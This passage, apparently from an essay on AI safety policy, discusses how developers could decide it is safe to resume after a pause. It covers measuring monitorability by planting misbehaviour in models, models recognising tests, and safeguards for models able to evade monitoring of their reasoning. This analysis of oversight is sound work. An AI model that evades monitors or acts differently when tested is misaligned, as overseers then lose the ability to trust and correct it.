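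Even with a better measure of when they must stop, developers would still need a way to decide when they may continue. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objected that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is, and that researchers are unlikely to find out soon. Monitorability is a sensible place to begin, because researchers can plant misbehaviour in a model and count how often a monitor catches it. But Pachocki himself expects the main ways of auditing alignment to work less well as models approach his proposed range, and he expects models to recognise tests more often. If so, the safeguard would become harder to build as models approached the threshold. Google DeepMind had met the same problem in February 2025, when it listed the safeguard for a model able to evade monitoring of its reasoning as "Future work". Twenty-one months later,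 OpenAI gave a replacement for that monitoring as its example of what developers still had to invent.
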